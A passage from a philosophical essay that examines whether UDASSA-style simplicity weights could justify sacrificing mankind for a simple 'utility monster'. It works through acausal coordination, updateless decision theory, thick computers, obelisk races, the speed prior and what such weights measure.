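The rule about changes compares the local increase with the other things we could do, and at 2⁻⁴¹⁰ the increase is still 128 times the value of a moment from everyone alive. Dai's reply depends on setting the 2⁻¹⁰⁰ aside because we can't alter it, so we can't then call the local increase negligible for being small next to it.

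If everybody loses one unit per moment and this local Felix gains one unit for one moment, the first match is worth as much as 128 moments, or about 13 seconds, from each of us. For a single match to be worth a century of everyone's life, the description and the search code together would have to fit into 82 bits instead of 110.

Further copies are worth less, because a program that outputs the second or the thousandth match must specify which match to output. If it specifies the number with the same code used for the doors in the endless corridor, all the later matches together have no more weight than the first. Pattern locators could then justify taking at most about 26 seconds from each of us for copies of this one string, however many we made. After that, another copy would count mainly through its address, as one more person would.

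This wouldn't necessarily end the sacrifices, since each simple creature has its own pattern. Anyone who accepted these weights would want to build one of each, starting with the simplest. About a thousand creatures with 110-bit descriptions would be worth as much as the first Felix, and people might keep building them for a long time. But the value of copying any one creature would have a fixed limit, which makes this case very different from Nozick's monster, whose appetite never ends.

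This calculation assumes that nothing matched Felix before we built it. If the search finds an earlier match elsewhere, the program has its output before the search reaches our copy.

The chance of an earlier match depends on the length of the record that the search compares with the world. If the record is 120 bits long and the contents of the world are random, a search through 2¹⁵⁰ places should turn up about 2³⁰, or a billion, matches by chance. With a 200-bit record, the expected number is 2⁻⁵⁰. Felix's record can be much longer than its 100-bit description, just as a million zeros are much longer than the instruction to print them, so we can't work out from the length of the description which case applies. Real matter also isn't random, and simple patterns may be more common in it than they would be by chance.

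Quantum branches make an earlier match more likely. A pattern search could go through all the branches and so avoid having to specify one, a requirement that worried Finney. But if physics gives a satisfied Felix any probability of forming by chance, one will form in some branch, and the search will find a match even if we never build one. We could then influence the search's output no more than the direct program's.

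We could make the search depend on us by specifying where to search, but this takes more bits. Suppose 70 of the 150 address bits are enough to specify Earth in the present century. A program that searches only there needs 300 + 70 + 100 + 10 = 480 bits, which is 30 more than the program that uses Felix's address, so searching for the pattern no longer saves bits. A few bits might still be enough if Felix had a simple feature unique on Earth. But that advantage would come from being conspicuous, and people could have it too.

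To get from "we can affect only the local copy" to "the local copy counts for about one person", Dai's reply must therefore assume that no program whose output depends on what we do can find Felix with many fewer bits than it takes to find one of us. This is true if addresses are the shortest locators for both. It is also true if Felix's pattern already occurs elsewhere and confining the search to Earth saves no bits. It is false if our Felix would be the first match anywhere in a world and the search program is short, and nobody knows the relevant lengths well enough to rule that out.

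### Why not just point?

So far, finding Felix or Bob has meant writing a program that starts from scratch. The reader who asked why we can't just point at someone suggested that pointing is itself a generalised program, which includes both the pointer and its target. Some process in the surroundings connects the two, much as an interpreter runs a program in a computer's memory.

How easy something is to point at depends on who is pointing, so pointing can't provide weights for every observer in every world. But if we only need to compare beings we can affect, a language built around our own position might be enough. Suppose the language has Earth at the present moment built in, and a program needs another 33 bits to point at any one of eight billion people. Pointing at a Felix on a laboratory bench also takes about 33 bits. The pattern locator needs 110 bits, 100 for the description and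 10 for the search code. Pointing is now the much shorter way to find Felix, so Felix counts for about as much as Bob.

Someone outside our world would still need hundreds of bits to find the place where this language starts, but those bits are the same for Felix and Bob, so they cancel when we compare the two. The question about pointing therefore gives Dai a reason to prefer addresses. Without that reason, his reply has to assume the preference.

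The drawback is that neighbours still count for more than distant people. If mankind spread to other galaxies, the people there could use a language centred on their own galaxy and reach the opposite ranking from ours. Two groups that affect only their own neighbours could tolerate this disagreement, but to make a joint decision they would first have to agree on a centre for their language.

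## The reply that joint action across worlds raises costs as much as benefits

Dai's point about the local copy treats each version of mankind as if it decided alone. But one premise of the 2013 argument was that all parallel versions of mankind will discover the same Felix. If they also reason alike, they will all make the same choice. So if we decide to serve Felix, every world like ours does too, and every copy of Felix with people nearby gains. A trillion small gains might together outweigh mankind even if no single one does.

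### Deciding alongside a copy

Suppose you and an exact copy of you sit in separate rooms, and each of you cares only about your own money. Each can either take $2 or send the other $5. Whatever your copy does, you are $2 better off if you take the money. But your copy has the same brain and the same information, so he will do whatever you do, and you will either both get $2 or both get $5. That seems a good reason to send the $5, even though your choice doesn't cause his. Acausal coordination means choosing in this way, as if your choice also settled the choices of similar deciders, when you can't affect what they choose.

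Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, applies the idea to the universe as a whole. He starts with a game adapted from Douglas Hofstadter, in which twenty people get the same letter and can't communicate. Each can add $2 to everyone else's payment or $5 to their own. Each player gets $38 if all cooperate, but only $5 if all add to their own payment. Hofstadter thought the players could reach the same decision without being copies of each other, because they would work it out by reasoning, as a child works out 507 divided by 13. If sound reasoning leads one player to cooperate, it should lead the others to cooperate too.

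Causal decision theorists disagree, because they judge an act only by what it causes. In a survey of professional philosophers that Oesterheld cites, about 30% took the causal side on Newcomb's problem, the best-known case of this kind, and 20% took the other. Causal decision theorists can usually stop at Dai's point about the local copy, unless the decision comes before the copying. If someone is going to copy you tonight, you can resolve today to cooperate tomorrow, and the copies will inherit your resolution by ordinary causation. On the many-worlds interpretation, the branches that split off after a resolution inherit it in the same way. So even a causal decision theorist has to consider what would happen if mankind committed all its future branches to Felix.

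### Choosing a policy before you know your world

Dai's own approach to such problems is updateless decision theory, which he first set out in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). He asks the reader to imagine being the decision algorithm of an AI. The algorithm has its own source code and a string that holds all its memories and sensory data, and it must choose an output. The wiki page *Updateless Decision Theory* defines the best algorithm as the one with the best mapping from observations to actions, judged across a probability distribution of whole world-histories. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the formula. If *P* is such a mapping, or policy, its value is

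EU(*P*) = the sum of *M*(*P*, *E*) × *U*(*E*) over all histories *E*

where *M*(*P*, *E*) is the probability of history *E* given the policy and *U*(*E*) is how good that history is. The algorithm finds the policy with the highest value before it receives any input. When the input arrives, it just looks up what the policy prescribes.

The usual test case is the counterfactual mugging. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails it asks you for $100. On heads it gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. The coin lands tails, and paying now can only cost you $100. But a policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, so an updateless decider pays. According to *Updateless Decision Theory*, causal decision theorists refuse once the coin has landed tails, although they would have agreed to pay if the predictor had asked them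 before the toss.

This matters for Felix because the person who pays does so for the sake of a world she isn't in. If that is reasonable, then even though the other copies of Felix are out of our reach, we have to add up what would happen in every world if everyone who discovers Felix made the sacrifice.

### The sacrifice happens as often as the benefit

Dai's answer was that a joint decision does make more copies of Felix happy, but it also raises the cost. Suppose there are *N* worlds of equal measure. In each of them the local Felix has measure *f* and would gain *a*, and mankind has a combined measure *h* and would lose *b* per person. If every world makes the sacrifice, the ratio of benefit to cost is

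*Nfa* / *Nhb* = *fa* / *hb*

and *N* has dropped out. To put numbers in, let the local Felix count for as much as one person, as it does when an address is the shortest way to find either of them. Eight billion people each lose one unit so that Felix can gain one:

| Number of worlds | Felix's total gain | Mankind's total loss | Loss per unit of gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8 billion | 8 billion |
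| 1,000 | 1,000 | 8 trillion | 8 billion |

The cancellation also preserves Felix's advantage when Felix outweighs mankind locally. With the ten-bit search code, a local Felix outweighed mankind by 128 to 1, and the ratio would be the same if a thousand worlds acted together.

The weighted sum has to include the people in every world, as well as every Felix. Joint action looked more promising because those people are easy to overlook. Felix is the same string in every world, so we naturally add up its gains, whereas mankind may differ from world to world and we tend to picture only our own. Someone who counts every Felix but only one mankind gets a ratio of *Nfa*/*hb*, which favours the sacrifice as soon as *N* passes eight billion. An updateless decider has even less reason to leave the other people out, since she chooses before she knows which world is hers and so has no home population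 whose loss could stand for all the rest.

The strength of the correlation doesn't matter much either. If our choice makes the same choice only 1% more likely elsewhere, we can count 1% of the benefits in those worlds, but we must also count 1% of the costs. Armstrong's *Anthropic Decision Theory* relies on "self-confirming linkings", which are beliefs about how one's decision relates to other agents' decisions that come true if the agents hold them. Many versions of mankind could perhaps link their decisions in this way and act as one, but they would then make a bad exchange more often.

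### Worlds that differ

Real worlds wouldn't all have the same *f*, *h*, *a* and *b*. Let *c*ᵢ be the weighted cost in world *i*, and *r*ᵢ the local ratio of benefit to cost. The benefit in that world is then *c*ᵢ*r*ᵢ, and the joint ratio is

(*c*₁*r*₁ + *c*₂*r*₂ + … + *c*ₙ*r*ₙ) / (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₙ)

This is an average of the local ratios, weighted by each world's share of the cost. An average can't exceed its highest value, so if no world has a good enough reason to make the sacrifice for its own Felix, the worlds together don't have one either.

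A high ratio of benefit to cost in a few worlds can still justify the sacrifice in all of them. Suppose the search code is short in some worlds, where the local ratio is 128, while in the others the ratio is one in eight billion. Nobody can tell which kind of world they live in. If the favourable worlds bear 1% of the total cost, the joint ratio is about 1.28 and everyone should make the sacrifice, including people in worlds where it does almost no good.

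This apparent support for joint action doesn't really depend on the other worlds. A person who never thought about them, and gave a 1% chance to the search code being short in her own world, would get the same 1.28. If people can find out which kind of world they live in, they can do better than either uniform policy. McAllister's formula allows a policy to prescribe different outputs for different inputs, so the best policy prescribes the sacrifice only where the code is short.

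### Where the cancellation fails

The derivation assumes that people lose wherever Felix gains. But suppose somebody whose choice matches ours lives in a simulation full of mindless puppets that she mistakes for real people. When she sacrifices them, Felix gains and nobody loses. This has the same structure as the counterfactual mugging, with the loss in our world and the gain in hers. With the numbers in the table, the joint sacrifice would be worthwhile if there were more than eight billion puppet worlds for every real one. A single puppet world would be enough if its program were more than 33 bits shorter than ours.

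The puppets have to be convincing, because if the person choosing in a puppet world can see that nobody will suffer, her input is different from ours, and the best policy has her help Felix while we do not. Such worlds therefore give us no reason to help him. If convincing puppet worlds outnumbered real ones by eight billion to one, we should expect to be in one of them ourselves. Ordinary doubt about whether our neighbours can suffer would then reduce the expected harm by the same factor, without any appeal to correlation.

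A different exception arises when benefits in separate worlds don't simply add up. Oesterheld's example is someone who wants a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to exist at least once, somewhere in the multiverse, and doesn't care about further proofs. If Felix had a wish of that sort, joint action would make things worse, because *N* populations would pay for one gain. (Average utilitarianism is another of his examples. But if the sacrifice doesn't change who exists, the average is the total divided by a fixed number, and *N* cancels as before.)

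The opposite kind of wish is more dangerous. Suppose the Felix from the direct program wants at least a thousand worlds to be full of spheres and gets nothing from 999. A thousand worlds acting together would then satisfy a creature with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, though any one of them acting alone would achieve nothing. The loss for one moment is 1,000 × 2⁻⁴¹⁷, or about 2⁻⁴⁰⁷, so the gain is larger by a factor of roughly 2³⁰⁷, which could not have been predicted from any local ratio.

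The case is coherent if a wish can come true without affecting whoever has it. It also requires a quota that the worlds in question are just enough to fill. In an infinite multiverse, any finite quota has probably already been met by chance. And a wish for fewer than a thousand such worlds seems about as simple as a wish for at least a thousand, so we would need to know a lot about Felix before making the spheres.

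### A decider inside the short program

Nearly all of Felix's weight comes from the direct program, which we can't influence causally. But if that program contained a process that decided as we do, our choice would be evidence about its output. Felix's weight is so large that even an extremely faint connection would outweigh a moment from everyone alive.

A fixed program's output is a mathematical fact, though, like a digit of pi. Oesterheld remarks that you can't determine the hundredth digit of pi by committing to output it and then saying "6". Your choice makes a difference to such a fact only if the fact already depends on how you choose. The program for Felix would therefore have to carry out something like our own reasoning about whether to serve Felix. If it did so by generating a population who face the same sacrifice, their losses would have the same enormous weight as Felix's gain,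 and the cancellation would return. The exception therefore requires a decider who reasons as we do, can be encoded in a hundred bits, and has nobody to sacrifice.

Perhaps we can't rule out a connection entirely, but one that faint could just as well be negative, so that our sacrifice would be a sign that the program prints a disappointed Felix. Oesterheld argues that negative correlations should be rare among agents who have thought about this kind of cooperation, because learning that one of them cooperates normally makes us expect more cooperation from the others. That argument doesn't apply to a hundred-bit program that doesn't think about cooperation. Assuming a tiny positive connection anyway, and multiplying it by 2⁻¹⁰⁰, is very much like paying Pascal's mugger.

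### How far correlation reaches

The correlation between exact copies is perfect, and it should survive trivial differences, such as one player's letter being in a different font. Oesterheld doesn't expect it to be strong in most real cases, so he relies on the large number of agents. If your cooperation makes each of a billion agents 1% more likely to cooperate, you can expect ten million more cooperators. He also thinks the idea has little use on Earth, where we usually have better evidence about what others will do. In one of his stories, a postal worker reliably tells you that eighteen of the nineteen other players have defected, so your own cooperation is no longer evidence of theirs.

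The reason for an act also limits how far it correlates with other people's acts. Oesterheld points out that if you act only because of some consideration, your act is no evidence of what people who don't know or care about it will do. Someone who serves Felix because of UDASSA can expect the same only from those versions of mankind that accept UDASSA, use a similar standard of simplicity and draw the same moral conclusion.

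The 2026 essay on UDASSA questions how many others' choices are correlated with ours. People sometimes say that you should vote because your choice goes together with those of many similar voters. The essay replies that if this argument is what persuades you to vote, your choice is correlated only with those of the few people whom such arguments move. It adds that your reading decision theory won't make your enemies nicer. A reader answered that nobody understands these correlations very completely, which seems fair. For now, the essay recommends mostly following ordinary causal reasoning, with a little extra kindness towards beings whose values differ from ours.

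These doubts reduce *N*, the number of worlds that would act together, but the ratio of benefits to costs doesn't depend on *N*. They weaken the exceptions more, because those require a particular kind of decider in a particular place.

### Trading with someone who can pay

So far all the deciders have done the same thing for the same beneficiary. In acausal trade, deciders with different values each help the others, because those who reason similarly will then probably help them too. Oesterheld imagines someone who cares only about reducing suffering and lives in a world with little of it left. She can achieve one more unit of what she wants, or 100 units of what people elsewhere want, such as art. An art lover in a world full of art and misery faces the reverse choice. If they think alike, each can help the other's cause without communicating, while giving up little of what they want themselves.

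The number of participants also cancels here. Suppose *n* agents each choose between gaining *b* for themselves and giving *d* to each of *k* agents picked at random. If they all give, each agent expects *n* × (*k*/*n*) × *d* = *kd*, so giving is better whenever *kd* is greater than *b*. An agent who could keep 10 units or give 4 to each of three others should give, because 12 is more than 10. In the Felix case, giving fails this test by a wide margin, because mankind would give up eight billion units to provide one.

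Felix also seems unable to give anything back, since a creature with one or two wishes presumably can't work out what strangers in other worlds want, let alone arrange it. But Oesterheld doesn't think a beneficiary has to repay its helper. In *Invitation to comment on a draft on multiverse-wide cooperation*, he says X may help Y even when Y can do nothing for X, because this makes it more likely that others in a similar position will help X. His example is a long list of people, each of whom can keep $2 or give $5 to the next person down. Nobody can repay the person above, but if they all reason alike and don't know their places, almost everyone does better when they all give.

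Felix doesn't belong on this list, even at the bottom. Everyone on it would give if they had the chance, because they expect the people above them to reason in the same way. Felix doesn't reason about such things, so it isn't a party to the arrangement. A party who cares about Felix could still ask for its wishes to be included. Felix would then have as much influence as that person has, and its own weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ would add nothing.

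A sponsor's influence depends on what it contributes to the deal. Oesterheld would like each value system to gain in proportion to the resources it contributes. If a millionaire and a beggar pooled their money and gave equal weight to both sets of wishes, the millionaire would be worse off than with no deal and would have no reason to join. The 2026 essay proposes something similar for a distant future in which civilisations have superintelligent advisers. Each would hold trading chips in proportion to the total measure of the moments in its universe that it controls.

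High-measure beings could then matter a great deal to us, provided they are capable. Suppose a civilisation resembles ours, except that its world needs a 290-bit program and ours needs a 300-bit one. Everything it does then has 1,024 times the measure of what we do. Suppose also that each side can carry out projects that sacrifice one unit of its own value to give the other side 100, before weighting. Each of their projects loses them 1,024 weighted units and each of ours gains them only 100, so they would want at least eleven of ours for one of theirs. One of their projects is worth 102,400 weighted units to us, so we would still gain if we had to supply tens of thousands of ours in return. They can make us accept worse terms the more measure they control.

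Such terms are harsh, but a trade within this range leaves both sides better off, and we can refuse any other. Felix has far more measure than this civilisation but doesn't control any of it, so it has no chips at all. (Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* of the field, now called evidential cooperation in large worlds, lists work up to 2025 but says that the subject isn't currently one of the organisation's research priorities.)

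Updateless agreements are less safe for the weaker side. In another of Oesterheld's examples, two men will each get control of part of a cake machine tomorrow. Each can send one cake to himself or 1.2 cakes to the other. The first likes strawberry twice as much as vanilla and the second has the opposite taste, but neither yet knows which flavour the machine makes. Both do best by agreeing that all the cake will go to whoever likes it more. If the two flavours are equally likely, each then expects 2.2 units of utility instead of the 1.5 he would get by keeping his own cake. The machine turns out to make vanilla. If the first man is updateless, he still keeps the agreement, so he gets nothing and the second gets 4.4.

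Mankind could end up like the man with no cake if it kept to a policy of serving whichever civilisations turned out to have the most measure. But he at least had an even chance of being the lucky one. To say that we had a fair chance of living in the high-measure world, we would need a probability of being one observer rather than another, which would reopen the dispute about the veil of ignorance.

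## Raising an observer's weight by building things

People can change the measure of a nearby observer by ordinary engineering, whereas in the cases so far, Felix and the distant civilisation, the other party's measure was a given. Dai's reply about the local copy doesn't help here, because it assumes that the local Felix counts for about as much as one person, and someone could build a local Felix that counts for far more. The 2013 comment suggested doing this by running Felix on a computer much thicker than human neurons.

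### Thick computers

The idea is older than Felix. Dai recalled that Finney had made the same point on a mailing list long before, and Christiano made it in 2011 while thinking about simulated minds. Suppose a computer is running a simulation of you, and all its parts are two atoms thick. If someone lifts the top layer off the bottom one, there are two computers, each one atom thick, running the same simulation.

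According to *Summary of UDASSA*, "copies count", even exact ones, so two thin computers give you twice as much weight as one. It is unclear how much weight the thick computer gave you before the split. If it gave you only as much as one thin computer, then lifting off a layer doubles your weight, although neither layer does anything new. It is also hard to say when during the lifting the extra weight appears. If the thick computer already gave you as much as two thin ones, the split doesn't change your weight, but then your weight depends on how thick your computer is.

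In *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse*, Christiano lets thickness count toward an observer's weight. He says that the split doubles the number of copies but makes each copy harder to specify, and that the two effects cancel. He therefore has to give up substrate independence, the view that it makes no difference what a mind runs on. He was content to do so because he had found his earlier treatment of simulated minds "wildly inconsistent".

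If plain coordinates are the shortest locators, doubling a computer's thickness doubles the number of addresses that point to it, which saves one bit. In the invented example, making the computer 2³⁰ times as thick would shorten the local Felix's description by 30 bits, from 450 to 420, and give it an eighth of mankind's weight. Three more doublings would make its weight equal to mankind's.

Such a machine would be large, but not absurdly so. Suppose Felix counts as one person when its computer has the volume of a human brain. If the computer had 2³³ times that volume, Felix would count for as much as everyone alive combined, and the computer would fit into a cube about 225 metres on each side.

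Felix's weight here doesn't depend on his simplicity. Alice would count for just as much if she were simulated in the same cube, and so would eight billion different people together, each simulated in a brain's volume of it. One of Christiano's readers objected that it makes little sense to give ten unique beings the same weight as ten that differ by a few bits. He thought most of us would much prefer a world of different people to one person on a very thick and inefficient computer.

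### Half the thickness or a coin toss

In a thought experiment Dai put to Christiano, you learn that you are living in a simulation on a computer two atoms thick. The person in charge lets you choose between being moved to a computer one atom thick and a coin toss that shuts the simulation down if it lands the wrong way. The move would halve your measure, and the toss would give you an even chance of losing all of it. Your expected measure is the same either way, so UDASSA seems to make you indifferent. Almost anyone would choose the move, which they wouldn't notice.

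Christiano had accepted the same tradeoff for copies, writing that there is no difference between two copies with probability 1/2 and one copy for certain. This is a little easier to believe for copies than for thickness, since two copies could go on to live different lives. But anyone who accepts it for copies and rejects it for thickness must again accept that splitting creates weight.

A later critic of UDASSA thought this might be tolerable. It leaves a vague boundary between one mind and two, and philosophers are used to vague boundaries around things that matter. But someone could still make a monster by slicing a thick computer into 2³³ thin ones, and the copies of Felix would together have as much weight as mankind.

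Neither method would work if exact copies added nothing. Dai had observed that we don't seem to value extra identical copies in proportion to their number, and that this conflicts with UDASSA. The conflict is hard to avoid because each copy adds programs that output the same string.

### Following a mind through time

Another reader thought Christiano had assumed the wrong kind of locator. Suppose a mind runs on a two-atom-thick computer that will lose a layer if a fair coin lands heads. With plain coordinates, only half as many addresses point to the mind after heads, so the mind should expect tails at odds of two to one. But a locator could give the coordinates of an early state of the computer and follow the computer through time. This program needs hardly any change to keep following the computer after a layer comes off, so the mind keeps nearly all its measure. If the computer splits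 into two working halves, the program needs an extra bit to specify which half to follow, so each half gets half the measure.

That looks like the right answer in both cases. Unfortunately, the plain addresses still contribute to the mind's measure. Losing a layer halves their contribution, and the importance of that depends on how long the tracking program is:

| Tracking program compared with plain address | Measure lost when the thickness halves |
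|---|---|
| 10 bits longer | just under 50% |
| Same length | 25% |
| 5 bits shorter | about 1.5% |

So tracking the computer removes most of the effect only if it saves bits, and it normally needs its own starting coordinates as well as the code for following. It might save bits if the computer began somewhere very easy to find. Otherwise, the starting coordinates are also more likely to hit a thick computer than a thin one. A builder could then switch Felix on in a thick computer, strip away all but one layer, and reuse the material without losing much of Felix's weight.

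The critic who was relaxed about vague boundaries also asked why addresses should depend on atoms. A program that picks out points in space will hit a thick computer more often than a thin one, but a program that picks from a list of computers, or of causal structures, might count the thick computer only once. Christiano himself described locating a mind as pointing to the network of causal relationships that make up its thoughts. Nobody has shown which of these methods is the shortest to specify, so the claim that a thicker computer gets more weight rests on a guess about which one is.

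### Markers

Mankind could defend itself by putting a recognisable marker in people's brains, as Dai suggested. Suppose the marker is an artificial material found nowhere else, 25 bits are enough to describe it, and another 35 specify a tenth of a second in the century when people carry it. A locator then needs 60 bits to find mankind at a given moment and 33 more to pick out one person. Each person's description falls from 450 bits to 393, and mankind's combined measure rises from 2⁻⁴¹⁷ to 2⁻³⁶⁰. The pattern-located Felix with ten bits of search code has a measure of 2⁻⁴¹⁰, so mankind now outweighs it by a factor of 2⁵⁰.

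But a marker raises an observer's measure most when nobody else has it. If a laboratory puts a different material into a single Felix, and that material also takes 25 bits to describe, the locator can stop after 60 bits because no other observer contains it. This Felix has a measure of 2⁻³⁶⁰, the same as all marked humans combined. A woman with a private marker would have the same measure. Not everyone could have a private marker of that length, since there are only about 34 million strings of 25 bits.

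Standing near a landmark can raise an observer's weight, just as carrying an object can. A reader asked Christiano whether, if someone made many copies of you and scattered them widely, you should expect to wake up near a supermassive black hole. Christiano answered that the theory does predict many such artefacts. He doubted that black holes would matter much, because they are rather complicated to specify, but he accepted that a landmark that was very easy to specify would matter.

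### A planet that thinks one thought at a time

One reader of the 2013 comment wrote that if a mind's weight depends on how easy it is to pick out from the universe, then a planet-sized mechanical computer running a single human-like mind would get more weight than a planet-sized quantum computer running trillions upon trillions of such minds.

Size alone doesn't produce this result. Suppose it takes 390 bits to specify the world and find either planet at the right moment. Those 390 bits are enough to pick out the mechanical mind. If the quantum computer runs 2⁴⁰ minds (about a trillion), picking out one of them takes another 40 bits. Each then has about a trillionth of the mechanical mind's weight, but together they have the same weight as it does. Running more minds on the planet would divide that total weight into smaller shares.

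The difference comes from how hard the machines are to read. A locator might be able to read a mind off the positions of large cogs with fairly simple instructions, while the instructions for extracting one from a quantum computer might be 20 bits longer. The one mechanical mind would then outweigh the trillion others together by a factor of about a million. The reader also pointed out that every detail of how closely the thinking corresponds to the raw physics would matter, even when two machines behave identically from the outside, and he called this highly counterintuitive.

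These weights would also favour inefficient machines. Using a whole planet to run one mind slowly on cogs would be better than using the same material to support a trillion minds, although we would normally think it wasteful. Someone who owned the quantum computer would have a reason to tear it down.

### Moving people to shorter addresses

Moving people can also raise their weight, without building a computer. An essay on the ethics of infinite worlds considers a utilitarian who weights people by how easily a computer can specify their location. The essay's objection is that she would give up a great deal to rearrange people, even when only a few exist.

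In the endless corridor, the weights fall as the door numbers rise, and they add up to 1. (The essay uses a simpler code whose weights don't have a finite total, but its objection works with this one.) Suppose the only people in the world are four happy ones, with a utility of 1 each, behind doors 100 to 103:

| Who lives where | Weighted sum |
|---|---|
| Four happy people behind doors 100–103 | 1/2,048 |
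| The same four behind doors 1–4 | 25/32 |
| The four behind doors 1–4, and a miserable person behind every other door | 9/16 |

Moving the four people down the corridor makes the world 1,600 times as good, though none of them is any happier. The move is still worth making even if it requires creating infinitely many miserable people with a utility of −1 each, because everyone behind doors 5 and beyond has a combined weight of only 7/32.

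A reader of the essay was willing to accept paying to move people, which he saw as moving them from less likely or less common worlds to more likely or more common ones. That is a good answer when the weights are probabilities, as they may be for quantum branches. But the four people in the corridor, like Alice and Bob, certainly exist whatever their weights, so paying to move them makes sense only if people behind low-numbered doors somehow exist more fully.

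### The obelisk race

The 2026 essay on UDASSA imagines what would happen if civilisations took the weights seriously. In a huge universe full of aliens, a locator needs many bits to find any particular civilisation, but the one with the biggest golden obelisk in the universe would be easy to describe. That civilisation could hold a party around it, and everybody's enjoyment would have an enormous weight. Aliens with other values would then want to build a bigger obelisk.

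Suppose the winner's weight is a thousand times what it would be without an obelisk, and building the obelisk uses a fraction *s* of the winner's resources. Before weighting, the winner's welfare falls to 1 − *s*, so winning is worth 1,000 × (1 − *s*), compared with 1 for a civilisation that doesn't build. Winning is therefore worth up to 99.9% of a civilisation's resources. The losers would have been better off not building, because they used resources and gained nothing.

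The writer allows that the race might do some good at first, by taking measure away from lifeless rocks and giving it to living planets. After that, one civilisation could gain measure only by taking it from another. The obelisk is a joke, and the writer expects a real race to involve something like an enormous computation with a very short description, such as working out remote digits of a mathematical constant.

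The race depends on the civilisations having different values. If they all wanted the largest weighted sum of welfare and agreed on what welfare is, they would put one landmark wherever life was going best and leave it there. With different values, each would want the weight for its own people or projects, and they would have to make a deal.

Acausal coordination could help civilisations reach an agreement without communicating. The essay suggests that they might agree to race less hard, or pool resources for one big obelisk, but it predicts that some would defect and that a significant share of resources would still go into racing. This pessimism seems justified, because defectors do much more damage in a landmark race than in the cooperation that Oesterheld describes. In his games, a few defectors among a billion cooperators reduce the benefits only slightly, whereas one defector in a landmark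 race can take the whole prize even if a billion other civilisations keep the agreement, and if they start building to stop it, the race resumes. An alien civilisation might also build the biggest obelisk for reasons unrelated to UDASSA.

### Summoning a world by writing

In the 2026 essay's other case, which needs no landmark, physicists find that the laws of our universe are very simple, so its measure is high. But it isn't an ideal place to live, because usable energy will eventually run out. Mathematicians devise the rules of a better world that has unlimited time and resources, and people add scans of their brains to the program for that world so that they will have lives there. Nobody can run the program, because our universe is too small to simulate an endless one.

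By itself, the new world has practically no weight. If a brain scan takes ten billion bits, the program is at least that long, and its measure is no more than about 2 to the power of minus ten billion. So people print the program and spread copies throughout the galaxies. A short program can now generate our universe, find the most common piece of text in it, and run that text as a program. Suppose our world takes 300 bits, finding the text 60, the instruction to run it 10, and the address of one moment in the new world another 60. The total is 430 bits, 20 fewer than a human moment takes today, so a moment in the new world counts about a million times as much as one of ours, even though the new world exists only as printed text.

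Printing works like thickening a computer, since doubling the number of copies saves about one bit when a program has to find one of them. But here the people who gain moral weight aren't running on any computer. The essay calls this result very silly. It is also dangerous, because the text doesn't have to describe a pleasant world. If somebody covered a galaxy with printed copies of the program for a world of endless torture, burning the paper would be one of the most important things anyone could do, even if no machine ever ran the program.

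This is also a problem for the causal reply to Felix. We can't affect a program that prints Felix directly, but we can affect what other short programs print if they generate our world and their output then depends on something in it. A builder who wanted to please simple creatures could do so by writing them down, without making any.

### The speed prior

A reader of the 2026 essay asked whether a different measure would prevent these cases. Jürgen Schmidhuber, one of the people whose ideas Finney credits in *Summary of UDASSA*, also proposed a speed prior, which penalises programs for running slowly as well as for being long. The essay's writer understood the penalty to be the logarithm of the running time, so a program that takes twice as long is penalised by one more bit.

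He concluded that this wouldn't help much. Aliens who lived about six billion years after the Big Bang would have an advantage of roughly one bit over us, because a program reaches them in about half the time. We could easily make up for that with a bigger obelisk. It doesn't seem to help against the written world either, since that world's program already contains the brain scans, and the people in it can begin their happy lives as soon as it starts.

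The reader objected that finding the largest obelisk or the most common text might take extremely long, because the program would have to simulate the universe very far into the future to compare them all. The writer answered that reaching a human being on a tiny planet 13 billion years after the Big Bang also takes a great deal of computation, and that the penalty for long computations is small because it is logarithmic. He thought a stronger penalty would make things worse, because it would favour strange hypotheses on which the world began yesterday.

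They may both be right about different searches. A program that runs the universe for a trillion years instead of 13.8 billion needs only about six more bits. Running it for 10¹⁰⁰ years takes about 300 more, which would cancel any saving in the invented example. If the universe never ends, a program that looks for the biggest obelisk of all time can never stop, since a bigger one might still appear. It would have to look instead for something like the first obelisk above some simply described size. The race to build that obelisk would be shorter, but civilisations would have no less reason to enter it.

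The speed prior does not reduce the advantage of thick computers. A program that generates our world takes just as long to reach a thick computer as a thin one, so both get the same penalty and the thick one still has more addresses.

### Choosing the locators

Each of these cases relies on a particular kind of locator, so it is tempting to blame the locator and keep the weights. If we allowed only some kinds, builders would have fewer methods left:

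| Locators allowed | What a builder can still do |
|---|---|
| Coordinates with the same length everywhere | Make a mind bulkier or copy it |
| Coordinates that are shorter near a starting point | The same, or move it closer |
| Positions on a list of minds | Copy it or move it up the list |
| Any program | All of these, or use markers, obelisks and writing |

Every row has problems, though the first three are much less bizarre than the last. But UDASSA doesn't let us choose a row, because the universal distribution includes every program by definition. Someone who bans locators that look for obelisks has a different measure and needs a new argument for it. The 2026 essay prefers a version of the theory in which short programs describe probability distributions over moments instead of single moments. But "draw from the moments near the largest obelisk" is also a short description, and the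 essay concedes that the race to build the largest obelisk remains.

The cases are therefore strong evidence against using the universal distribution, as it stands, to decide how much people matter, but not against unequal weights in general. Alice can't raise the squared amplitude of her quantum branch by building things in it, so people couldn't compete for branch weight that way. Dai also suggests that the probabilities might favour the neighbourhood of the Big Bang. If weight depended only on where and when a mind began, a person's weight would be fixed for life, though parents could still give a child more weight by having it sooner.

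## Treating weights as care instead of probability

An obelisk can raise an observer's weight only if the weight belongs to the observer, as a degree of existence or a chance of being that observer. If the weight is how much somebody cares about the observer, the person who cares can decide not to let obelisks affect it. Several writers have rejected or loosened the first premise of the 2013 argument, that the chance of being someone is a natural weight for that person's utility. They disagree about what should replace it, and under one of their proposals Felix keeps its full weight.

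### What a weight might measure

In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, Dai compares four accounts of what the probability of a possible world measures, and finds a difficulty with each:

| What the probability measures | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Belief about which single world is real | It seems arbitrary which world gets to be real, and most possible worlds have no life in them |
| Belief about which of many real worlds you are in | Before you observe anything, you have no reason to favour any world, but the weights can't all be equal |
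| How real each world is | It seems arbitrary which worlds are more real |
| How much you care about each world | This seems arbitrary too, but perhaps people are allowed to have arbitrary values |

A probability that you hold before observing anything should express total ignorance, but every candidate contains some information. The universal distribution, for example, depends on the choice of a universal computer, and nobody can say where that information came from. Dai leans towards treating the weights as a measure of care because arbitrariness is least of a problem on that account.

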